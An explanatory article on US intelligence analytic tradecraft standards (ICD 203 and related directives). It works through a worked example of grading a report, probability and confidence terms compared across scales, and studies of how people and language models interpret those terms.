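# Analytic tradecraft standards: grading intelligence and policy analysis by its reasoning

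## Why intelligence analysis is graded on its reasoning

Analytic tradecraft standards are written rules for how intelligence analysts should source, reason through and present their conclusions. Agencies use them to train analysts and to grade reports after they are issued. The best-known set is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues for all US intelligence agencies. Graders who use it look mainly at a report's sources, its statement of uncertainty, the alternatives it weighs and its logic. They can do most of this without knowing whether the report turned out to be right.

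They grade the analytic product, a finished report that gives a decision-maker an agency's judgments and the reasons for them. For example, a paper explaining what an intercepted phone call and forty other items of raw intelligence suggest about a foreign army's plans is a product. Some products are short and daily, like the President's Daily Brief, which a briefer delivers in person before taking the president's questions back to the agencies. Others are long and formal, like a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the agencies' joint view of a subject. Readers include presidents, defence officials, diplomats, military commanders and police. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, gives such products three purposes: to make sense of a confusing situation, to warn of a threat or an opportunity, and to persuade the reader to act while there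 is still time. Analysts may lay out the evidence so that the reader reaches their conclusion, but they do not tell the reader what to do.

### Why the outcome is a poor guide

The obvious way to judge such a report is to compare its claims with what happened, which is called outcome-based evaluation. Agencies have tried this since early in the Cold War, with little success. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for the British government, reviewed 36 of its papers on communist intentions. Riehle recounts that its reviewers marked 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". But the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean invasion of 1950, and these failures didn't count because the tally covered only written judgments. The reviewers also admitted that they had drafted some judgments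 "somewhat equivocally", which made them hard to prove wrong.

Reviewers must also decide how long to wait before grading a judgment. In March 1950 the same committee judged a major war with the Soviet Union unlikely before 1952 but set no end date, so a reviewer could have put off grading that judgment for the rest of the Cold War. The CIA's Office of National Estimates had similar trouble from 1955 with its "validity studies", which sorted old judgments into on target, off the mark and cannot tell. Its staff usually waited six to twelve months, but this often did not help because the answer lay inside a foreign government that was still just as hard to see into. Abbot Smith, who later ran the office, wrote in 1969 that "it proved to be impossible" to work out a batting average for the estimates.

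Even when an outcome is known quickly and publicly, it is weak evidence of the quality of a single judgment, because it depends partly on luck. Suppose one analyst weighs several independent sources, considers why the plotters might back down, and puts the chance of a coup at 80 per cent. The ringleader then falls ill and no coup happens. A colleague predicts a coup in the country next door based on a rumour from one unchecked source, and it happens. Grading on outcomes alone would rank the careless colleague higher.

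If the careful analyst's predictions come true 80 per cent of the time and the colleague's half the time, and the two cases are independent, then on one question each the careful analyst comes out ahead with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The colleague comes out ahead with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and they tie the other half of the time. Telling the two apart takes many comparable questions, and coups are too rare to supply them quickly.

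Even a long record of correct predictions can be a poor measure of an analyst's reasoning if the lazy answer is usually right. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) recounts a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and dismissed all of his colleagues' predictions of war. "I was only wrong twice," the researcher reputedly said. At one dismissal a year, the researcher would have been right about 96 per cent of the time but missed both world wars.

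A correct warning can look like a mistake, because the reader may act on it and prevent the event. Scholars call this a self-negating prophecy. General Martin Herem, who took command of Estonia's defence forces in 2018, reportedly told the force's intelligence chief that "Failure is written into your job description". If the chief predicts an attack and Estonia's mobilisation deters it, critics will complain of a false alarm. The chief also fails if war comes without a warning.

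Grading people by whether their predictions came true can do damage. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. According to Betts, Chief of Staff David Elazar lost credibility by being wrong in May, and so could not persuade colleagues in October, when he was right.

Agencies have also asked whether a report changed a decision, but that depends at least as much on the reader as on the report. In October 1990 a US estimate forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that ethnic conflict would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June. Riehle thinks the estimate would have scored well on most of today's standards. Its forecast was right, but it had little effect because senior officials were busy with the Soviet Union, and two of them already considered themselves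 experts on Yugoslavia.

The remaining option is process-based evaluation, which judges an analysis by its reasoning and presentation rather than by whether events bore it out. A grader can do this the week a report appears, using little more than the report itself, and will rank the careful coup analyst above the careless one whether or not the coup happens. The drawback is that the grader scores the reasoning and presentation visible in the report instead of its accuracy, which is what the reader wants.

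### From two failures to a directive

US intelligence agencies were grading analysis by its reasoning before the law required it; the CIA had a Product Evaluation Staff in the 1980s. Congress made such grading compulsory because of two intelligence failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate that badly misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Official inquiries put most of the blame on the agencies. *Senate Report 108-359* (2004), from the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, called the 9/11 Commission's report the "immediate genesis" of the committee's reform bill, and Congress enacted the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* that December.

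Much of the Act concerns who runs what, and it put a new Director of National Intelligence over the agencies. Section 1019 deals with the quality of analysis. It obliges the Director to make some person or office responsible for ensuring that finished products are "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", draw on all available sources and show proper tradecraft. That reviewer may oversee analysis in general but may not help to write any particular product. Each review should cover whether the products are or do the following (the quoted words are from the Act):

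- "based on all sources of available intelligence", so that analysts do not overlook what another agency holds;
- "properly describe the quality and reliability of underlying sources", so that a reader can tell a proven informant from a rumour;
- "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence", so that a reader knows how far to lean on each judgment;
- keep the "underlying intelligence" separate from what analysts assume or conclude, so that a reader can tell what the agency learned from what its staff inferred;
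- "incorporate, where appropriate, alternative analyses", meaning other readings of the same evidence.

Being right is not among the five. Congress had just watched two disasters of prediction, and it wrote a test of method.

Two neighbouring sections of the 2004 Act support this. Section 1017 calls for a process to ensure that agencies challenge their own conclusions through "red-team analysis", and section 1020 gives analysts at ODNI someone to approach about politicised or biased work.

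ODNI turned the statute's tests into ICD 203, dated 21 June 2007. James Clapper, then Director, signed a revised version on 2 January 2015, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), and the office has since made technical amendments, including a requirement for annual training. The 2015 text has five Analytic Standards: objectivity, political independence, timeliness, use of all available sources, and a fifth that contains nine tradecraft standards. The test about using all sources became an Analytic Standard, and the other four tests became the first four tradecraft standards. The remaining five cover relevance, argument, consistency with earlier judgments, accuracy and visuals. Although accuracy is a standard, Riehle reports that ODNI's reviewers normally leave it ungraded because it is so hard to determine. Each agency must also run its own reviews against the same standards.

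In December 2025, Congress removed from the law the yearly briefing to its intelligence committees on the reviews' findings, according to the amendment notes in the US Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The Code now provides instead for an annual survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity. Congress has not changed the five tests it wrote in 2004.

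### Whether analysts were the problem

All this assumes that bad analysis was a large part of the problem, which many scholars doubt. Betts argued in 1978 that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. On this view, reorganising analysis cannot prevent such failures, and most proposed cures create new problems.

Later critics applied the argument to the two failures behind the Act. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, surveyed this literature and found that most of it blamed the state as a whole more than its analysts. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, points to bureaucratic inertia, the self-interest of politicians and the fragmentation of the US government. Official panels made many reform proposals before September 2001, 28 per cent of them for better cooperation between agencies and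 the rest of government, but many were never carried out. One reason is that the official supposed to coordinate the agencies controlled only 15 per cent of the intelligence budget. John Gentry identifies six categories of failure by a state to protect itself from surprise, and argues that neither of the two involving analysis fits September 2001.

The Iraq case is less clear. A source codenamed Curve Ball supplied much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only US intelligence official who had met this source raised doubts with the CIA. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force answered that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", but conceded in the same message that "a sentence or two of warning" might be owed. Mark Phythian, a scholar of intelligence, treats the exchange as evidence that politics mattered more than tradecraft,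 and it is hard to read it otherwise. Still, the Act's test on sources is meant for cases where a major judgment rests on an unreliable source. A reviewer who enforced that test would have wanted the analysis to state the doubts, though the White House might not have cared.

Another complaint is that the standards are irrelevant no matter who was to blame, because good analysts already followed them and they are too broad to teach anyone anything.

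In reply to the critics, Marcoci and colleagues take no side on who caused the two failures and agree that ICD 203 could not by itself prevent the next great surprise. But they note that the critics concede some ground. Gentry accepts that "the room for analytical error is large", and Betts allowed that reorganisation could bring minor improvements. If analysts make some avoidable errors, standards that catch a few of them are worth having, even if presidents go on ignoring good reports. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it turns a political argument into an empirical one about whether the standards catch any errors.

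### Three assumptions behind the standards

Marcoci and colleagues argue that grading analysis against these standards can improve accuracy only if graders can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture what good reasoning consists of, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

Consistency, or reliability, is the degree to which different graders give the same product the same score. If one grader calls a report's sourcing excellent and another calls it poor, the report's score depends on who grades it. ICD 203 is written in ordinary language, with words like "properly" and "appropriate", so graders may not agree on how to apply it.

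Graders can agree almost perfectly and still learn little about the reasoning, as they would if they only counted footnotes. Comparing ICD 203 scores with an independent expert assessment of the same reports can test whether the standards capture good reasoning. Some critics expect the two to match poorly because they think analysis aims at insight and wisdom, which no checklist of procedures can define.

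Predictive validity is the degree to which a product's process score predicts the accuracy of its judgments. Reliability limits it. If graders' errors are random, the correlation between scores and accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation can be no higher than 0.5, however good the standards are. High reliability does not guarantee that scores predict accuracy, as the example of the graders who count footnotes shows.

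The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers describe the agencies' faith in this last link as a "massive institutional bet". Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of ICD 203, said that data on thousands of products showed "we're getting better". Analysts were getting better at meeting the standards, but this makes them more accurate only if the link holds. There is also no agreement that accuracy is the whole aim, since analysts might instead try above all to prevent surprise or to be useful to policymakers. Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates in the 1950s, thought it nearly impossible to determine how accurate the Office was. Marcoci and colleagues are more hopeful that researchers can overcome at least some of the obstacles, but their own experiments dealt with consistency and good reasoning and left accuracy for later work.

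## What the nine standards ask of a report

ICD 203 has five Analytic Standards, and the first four mostly concern how analysts and agencies behave. In ODNI's published text, analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and changing earlier judgments when new developments call for it. They must not shape an assessment to suit a particular audience or policy, and they must deliver it while the reader can still act on it. They should also use all the relevant information and work with intelligence collectors to fill any gaps.

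A grader who has only the finished report cannot tell, for example, whether its author overlooked a file in another agency or whether the report arrived the day after the decision. The fifth Analytic Standard, which consists of the nine tradecraft standards, is easier to check because it covers what analysts put in the report itself.

Analysts apply the nine standards according to the report's purpose, deadline and readers, so a two-paragraph note written overnight in a crisis need not be as thorough as a National Intelligence Estimate. The standards mostly describe what analysts "should" do, and "must" introduces a requirement only in the rules on words for probability and confidence.

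### A faulty paragraph, marked standard by standard

Suppose an analyst writes the following about two invented countries, Torva and Osmia. Bridging vehicles carry sections of temporary bridge that an army can lay across a river.

> Sources report that about 40 bridging vehicles have reached the Torvan army base at Kelm since early May. The base is 30 kilometres from the River Sarn, which forms the border with Osmia. Torva has recalled some of its military engineers from leave. Relations between the two countries have been poor since last year's fisheries dispute. The vehicles give Torva the means to put tanks across the Sarn within hours. It is therefore possible that Torva may be preparing to seize territory on the Osmian side, and the situation bears watching.

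A grader would find something to mark down under every standard:

1. Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources. "Sources report" could mean a satellite, an intercepted order or a rumour from a taxi driver, and the reader cannot tell whether there are five sources or one. A grader wants to know what each source is, how it came by the information and what reasons there are to doubt it.

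2. Analysts should express and explain uncertainty: how likely the event is, how solid the basis for that judgment is, and where the doubt comes from. This analyst hedges twice ("possible", "may") and still gives no likelihood. One reader could take the phrase to mean 5 per cent and another 50. The paragraph also leaves out what the agency does not know, such as what orders the engineers have.

3. A reader should be able to tell intelligence from assumptions and judgments. An assumption is something the analyst supposes in order to frame or support the argument, and a judgment is a conclusion. If the argument hangs on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Here the word "therefore" hides one: that Torva would bring bridges so close to the border only in order to cross it. The sentence about tanks also reads like a reported fact, though it is the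 analyst's own estimate.

4. The report should assess plausible alternatives, especially when the uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would do great harm. The paragraph offers only an attack. But Torva took similar equipment to Kelm for exercises in 2019 and 2022, and an exercise would explain the vehicles just as well. Adding a line that Torva "may have other plans" would not be enough, because analysts should discuss matters such as an alternative's likelihood and name signs that would make it more or less likely.

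5. The subject should matter to the reader, and the analyst should spell out the implications. In this example 300 US military trainers live in a camp on the Osmian side of the river, and the paragraph does not mention them.

6. Graders look for a clear main message at the start, with evidence and coherent reasoning behind it. The analyst puts the message in the last sentence, behind a fisheries dispute that adds nothing to the argument. The analyst also leaves out contrary evidence, a report that no extra ammunition has reached the base.

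7. Readers should learn whether a judgment is new, unchanged or different from the last one, and what led to any change. In March the same agency saw almost no chance of an attack. Someone who remembers that cannot tell whether the agency has changed its mind.

8. Judgments should be as accurate and precise as the evidence allows. Nothing that happens on the river could ever show that the situation did not bear watching.

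9. Analysts should use visuals where these convey the information better than words. A map would show the base, the river and the camp at a glance. A bad map can also fail: an arrow drawn across the river would suggest an invasion plan for which the analyst has no evidence.

A grader who scores each standard separately may penalise the same fault twice. The missing exercises, for example, weaken the paragraph under both the fourth and sixth standards.

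With the faults repaired, the paragraph might read:

> Torva is likely preparing a river-crossing exercise near Kelm this summer and is very unlikely to attack Osmia before 30 September. In March we saw almost no chance of an attack. We have raised our estimate because commercial satellite images from 3, 11 and 19 May show that about 40 bridging vehicles have reached Kelm since early May. Torva took similar equipment there for exercises in 2019 and 2022. A clerk in the base's supply office, who handles the delivery records and has reported accurately for four years, says no extra ammunition has arrived. We have moderate confidence in these judgments, because the clerk is our only source on ammunition and we do not know what orders the engineers have. We assume that Torva would stock ammunition at Kelm before an attack. If it could supply its troops from elsewhere, an attack would be more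 likely than we think and would come with less warning. We would also raise our estimate if ammunition or field hospitals appeared at Kelm. An attack would put 300 US military trainers at Orlen within range of Torvan artillery, and moving them out by road would take about two days.

The new version is about twice as long and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. To write it, the analyst had to find out who the sources were, look up the March report and ask what else the vehicles could be for. Rules about presentation might improve the thinking behind a report mainly by requiring this kind of work. The paragraph would deserve the same grades even if Torva attacked in July.

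### Endnotes, descriptors and AI tools

A separate directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), gives the detailed rules for sourcing. It applies to the types of product that agencies designate. In these, analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote should point to the most original source that is fit for use. For the satellite image of 19 May, it would give the company that took the image, a unique catalogue number, and the image's title, date and classification. Analysts may also list background reading separately, but not just to show how much they read.

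An endnote helps readers find a source, but they also need a source descriptor, a short account of what makes a single source more or less credible. It can cover the source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary planted it. The clerk's descriptor in the rewritten paragraph covers access and track record but not motive, so a strict grader might ask whether the clerk is providing information for money. For secret sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the original intelligence report, and they must flag and explain any substantial change. This makes it harder for a source first described as "untested" to be called "reliable" by the time the analysis reaches the president.

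Analysts can also write a source summary statement, which weighs the sources together. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and where they support or contradict one another. For the Torvan report it might read:

> Our judgments rest on satellite images and one human source. The images are strong evidence of the vehicles but reveal little about Torva's plans. Our view that an attack is very unlikely depends most on the clerk's report on ammunition, which no other source confirms.

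A reader learns from this that the reassuring half of the assessment depends heavily on one clerk, which would be hard to work out from the endnotes. ODNI strongly encourages these statements, particularly for complex reports, but does not require them.

In an emergency, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing, but it must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. Agencies also strip the sourcing from anything they release to the public, so outsiders who grade a public version cannot fairly judge it on the first standard.

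ICD 206 dates from January 2015 and has no specific rules for citing AI tools. ODNI provided them in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which was signed on 2 December 2024 and covers public, commercial and open-source material. In the same standard, ODNI also tells agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Federal News Network reported that ICS 206-01 replaced a 2017 standard that was not public.

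Pangea Research's guide for practitioners quotes the new standard at length and explains its three categories. Publicly available information is anything open to the public, such as a news article. Commercially available information is data that companies normally sell, lease or license, such as a satellite image. Open-source intelligence is what analysts produce from these materials to answer an intelligence question. According to the guide, the line between public and commercial material matters because a reader may have to pay to check a commercial source. The definitions overlap, though, since publicly available information includes things that anyone can buy.

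When analysts use data from a reseller, they should cite who created or owns the original data, where it is stored and what the reseller changed. They should also keep, for at least a year, a copy of any fast-changing source that shaped their conclusions. Without a copy, a grader can't check a claim against a social media post that its author has since deleted.

The rules on AI were new in 2024. If a computer-vision model counted the 40 bridging vehicles, the analyst should document the model, its training data, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst set. With a low threshold, some of the 40 might be ordinary lorries. A generative model's output also depends on its version, the prompt and any standing instructions, so a reader needs those as well. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser on open-source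 intelligence, says analysts can now cite an AI system's judgments and scores along with "how they were determined".

Pangea Research compares such a citation to the description of a human source, with the training data corresponding to the source's access and the accuracy rate to its reliability. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because if a language model summarises ten field reports, even a careful description of the model doesn't help the reader judge the quality of those reports. Under ICD 206 the analyst should still cite the reports, because they are the more original source.

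### Accuracy in a list about method

Eight of the nine standards concern how analysts reason and write. The other, listed eighth in the directive, requires accurate judgments, which a grader usually cannot check when the report appears. ODNI narrows this requirement by asking analysts for the most accurate judgments possible "based on the information available and known information gaps", so a judgment that followed from the best available evidence does not break the standard just because it turned out to be wrong. Accuracy here also means that readers should understand the message the analyst meant to send.

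Under the eighth standard, analysts should also present every judgment useful to the reader, and must not avoid the hard ones just "to minimize the risk of being wrong". This warning is needed because several other standards reward caution. An analyst could describe every source, weigh three alternatives, explain all the doubts and still conclude only that Torva bears watching. That wouldn't help an official decide whether to move the trainers. To meet the standard, the analyst has to say what will happen, how likely it is and by when.

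A grader can check that commitment when the report appears, by asking whether anyone will later be able to tell if the judgment was right. The British reviewers of 1951 admitted that they had worded some of their own judgments too equivocally for anyone to tell. The rewritten Torvan paragraph passes because everyone will know by 30 September whether Torva has attacked. But ODNI's reviewers normally leave the whole standard ungraded, according to Riehle, so they forgo a check that does not depend on the outcome.

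### Whether relevance comes too low on the list

Relevance to the reader is the fifth of the nine standards, and some practitioners think it should be more prominent. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, points out that the standard appears on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so analysts could reasonably conclude that it is not a primary concern. The article follows Sherman Kent, who defined intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action. On this view, even careful analysis is useless if it comes too late or has no link to a decision. Political and military leaders can also get analysis from private companies now, so they have less reason to read an agency's analysis if it answers the wrong question, even if it is done well.

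The order of the nine standards is weak evidence for the complaint, since ICD 203 doesn't rank them. Timeliness is also one of the five Analytic Standards, and ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) is a separate directive on making reports easier to use and share. A better argument for the complaint is that graders can check endnotes far more easily than they can find out whether a report helped anyone, so an agency that trains its analysts on the grades may get better endnotes without getting more useful reports. The article's author accepts that more stress on relevance and speed will leave less room for rigour.

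The author proposes reaffirming relevance as a core principle and building closer contact between analysts and decision-makers, so that analysts don't have to guess what readers want. For work that uses AI, the standards would also cover the data that went into the system, a traceable record of prompts, and the reasons for choosing a model. ICS 206-01 already deals with some of this in citations. The author thinks the agencies' recent directive on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), helps but leaves more to do.

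The author's last proposal is that analysts show uncertainty in graphics as they do in text, because a polished graphic can make a weak judgment look certain. Agencies have rules for endnotes about as detailed as a publisher's style manual, but few for dashboards and interactive maps. This proposal looks the easiest to defend, because the ninth standard already extends the other eight to visuals but gives analysts little guidance on how to apply them.

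### The version in force

The nine standards have not changed since January 2015. ODNI has since added two technical amendments, but neither alters them. One makes the analytic ombuds, a senior official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation, an independent entity within the office and the head of a network of ombuds across the agencies. The other adds the requirement for annual training. Before that, agencies only had to address the standards "properly" in their training programmes, as an earlier copy from ODNI shows.

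The official file dates the ombuds amendment 21 January 2022, which is almost certainly wrong, because the amendment cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022. The memorandum's number is 2022-01273, and an office that numbers its papers in order would be unlikely to reach 1,273 by the third week of January. The official probably signed the amendment after August. The training amendment is undated but must be the later of the two, because it describes ICD 203 as already amended. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023.

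No newer version appeared in 2025 or in the first months of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' dated list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes none, although it records that directives on diversity and gender identity were rescinded in January 2025. ODNI's own list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203, ICD 206 and ICS 206-01 in April 2026. It appeared under a notice that all such policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction", so a revision may still come. One passage is already out of date because it requires the office to prepare its review findings for Congress, which no longer requires the yearly briefing on them.

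Agencies still invoke the standards, sometimes with more serious results than a low grade. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised. It said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds. The president appoints that board, so it is an awkward judge of whether analysis is free of politics.

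ODNI is shrinking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that about 20 people had left its intelligence council or lost their posts there, including senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe. Those officers produced analysis rather than grading it, but ODNI must also review every agency's work. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served in Trump's White House, said in the same article that the administration had set out no vision for the office "other than it should be smaller".

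## Stating likelihood and confidence

The standard on uncertainty is the only one of the nine with a table of numbers. An analyst who states how likely something is must use one of two sets of terms, and ODNI ties each term to a range:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
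| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of likelihood terms within a report. Those who mix sets must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing, because a reader who sees both "likely" and "probable" may look for a difference. Adjacent ranges share an endpoint, so an analyst can call a chance of exactly 20 per cent either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The table does not include "possible", "may" or "could".

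Without such a table, readers can take a phrase to mean better odds than the writer intended. In 1961, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave Cuban exiles about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this expected people to read it as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Under ICD 203, the Chiefs would have had to write "unlikely".

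### Two kinds of doubt in one sentence

Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks an event or hypothesis is, and confidence level is how solid the analyst thinks the basis for that judgment is. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, with high confidence. They might also say 50 per cent for a bent coin they had never seen tossed, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their estimate.

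ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This sentence about Torva breaks the rule:

> We have moderate confidence that Torva is very unlikely to attack Osmia before 30 September.

A hurried reader may blend the two and conclude that an attack is only somewhat unlikely. The analyst should split them up:

> Torva is very unlikely to attack Osmia before 30 September. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because it depends heavily on one clerk's report that no extra ammunition has reached the base.

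The split alone would satisfy the rule, but the standard also requires the analyst to explain the doubt, which is why the analyst mentions the clerk. A grader should check that the explanation supports the statement it is attached to. If the analyst had written "we have high confidence because Torva has no reason to attack", the reason given would support a low likelihood, and the reader still would not know how good the evidence was. The grader can also check that the term for likelihood comes from the table.

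Analysts do not always distinguish likelihood from confidence. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment included a guide to fourteen probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them and gave confidence levels instead.

### The British yardstick

British analysts use a similar scale called the Probability Yardstick, which Defence Intelligence first developed in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The current ranges, most of them approximate, are in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

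| UK term | UK range | ICD 203 band in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| remote chance | above 0 to 5% | 1–5% |
| highly unlikely | 10–20% | 5–20% |
| unlikely | 25–35% | 20–45% |
| realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% | 45–55% |
| likely or probable | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| highly likely | 80–90% | 80–95% |
| almost certain | 95% to below 100% | 95–99% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so no estimate can fall into two bands, but an analyst who believes the chance is 37 per cent has to round it down to "unlikely" or up to "realistic possibility". The British and ICD 203 scales differ most in the middle. ICD 203 has a band centred on 50 per cent, while the British "realistic possibility" band stops just short of 50, so the British scale has no term for an even chance. A 42 per cent chance of an attack would be "unlikely" under ICD 203 but the much more alarming "realistic possibility"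 on the British scale.

NATO has a third scale, with only five bands. An 85 per cent chance is "very likely" to an American analyst, "highly likely" to a British one and "likely" in a NATO report, where the word covers 60 to 90 per cent. Someone who reads all three needs to know which scale a report uses.

The British rules on confidence are more developed than the American ones. British analysts choose a rating of high, moderate or low with an evaluation tool that covers the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. ICD 203, the American directive, mentions some bases for confidence, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but has no procedure for choosing a level, so two analysts with the same evidence could reasonably choose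 different ones.

### What readers take the words to mean

A table helps only if readers use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do, in a study of 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the probability words alone, with a link to the ICD 203 table, with a pop-up showing the numerical range, or with the range in brackets.

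The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, a reader who thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent overlaps the official range of 5 to 20 per cent by 10 points. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the score is 53 per cent. The average score was 32 per cent with words alone, 39 with the link, 40 with the pop-up and 66 with the brackets. Fewer than half of the people given a link clicked on it.

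This measure is harsh, because a reader who gives a narrow range inside the official one scores lower for being precise. Agreement was higher for readers' best estimates, 59 per cent of which fell in the official range with words alone and 82 per cent with brackets. On both measures, agreement was much higher with brackets. Readers agreed least with the table on "unlikely", and their estimates were much more scattered for the two negative terms than for "likely" and "very likely".

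Readers may not need words such as "likely" if they are given percentages. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, analysed answers from 1,202 Americans and Canadians who read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive (or die), some read NATO's percentage range, and some read both. Among people who had first seen NATO's full table, 40 per cent of those given only a word made a best estimate inside the right range, compared with 69 per cent of those given the percentages, with or without the word.

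The typical estimate was close to 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely", which is alarming because the words are opposites. More than a third of the people who saw only a word answered within a point of 50. Some may have meant "don't know", and the phrase "half of these civilians" may have suggested the number. Some participants were also careless, since nearly a third of those given the printed range still gave an estimate outside it. The comparison between formats is still valid because the researchers assigned people to formats at random, but officials who read intelligence every day would probably do better with every format.

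If analysts give a likelihood in both words and numbers, the order may matter. The European food-safety document *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people read either "unlikely (20% chance)" or "20% chance (unlikely)". Those who saw the word first tended to associate the phrase with outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it, while the answers of those who saw the number first fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

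### How AI models read and use the terms

AI models now also read and write probability words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's readings of some of these words but not others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven words, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

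The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave almost identical numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. So when a model writes that an attack is "unlikely", a human reader will tend to picture a lower chance than the model would assign to that word. The gap looked slightly larger for negative words, but the researchers call that result only suggestive.

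In another test, each model received a number, chose a matching word, and was then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The larger models generally did well, so this inconsistency seems to be mainly a problem with small models.

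This test presented the words alone, without the ICD 203 table or a surrounding report. Context can distort a model's reading. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but much less. An AI grader with incorrect information about Torva might therefore misread what the analyst wrote about it.

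Using a hedge well is a separate skill from interpreting it, and GPT-4o could apparently define "very likely" sensibly while attaching it to answers that were mostly wrong. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions with verbal hedges, then found the probability for each hedge that best fitted the correctness of the answers. The value for "very likely" was 0.355, while people take it to mean about 0.85. The value for "likely" was zero, which suggests that some of these values rest on very few answers. GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models in the other study, where it translated between words and numbers quite consistently, with an average error of 7 points.

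GPT-4o is an old model and this was one quiz, so the figures themselves may not apply to newer systems. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to train a model to choose its hedges according to the numbers people associate with them.

### Scoring a probability

Even a reader who has memorized the table loses some information, because the band is wider than the analyst's estimate. Measuring that loss requires a way to score probabilities.

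Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated analyst gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If one country in twenty has a coup each year, an analyst who says 5 per cent for every country will be well calibrated but won't help readers tell which countries are at greater risk.

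The Brier score accounts for both problems. For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. Researchers average the scores over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

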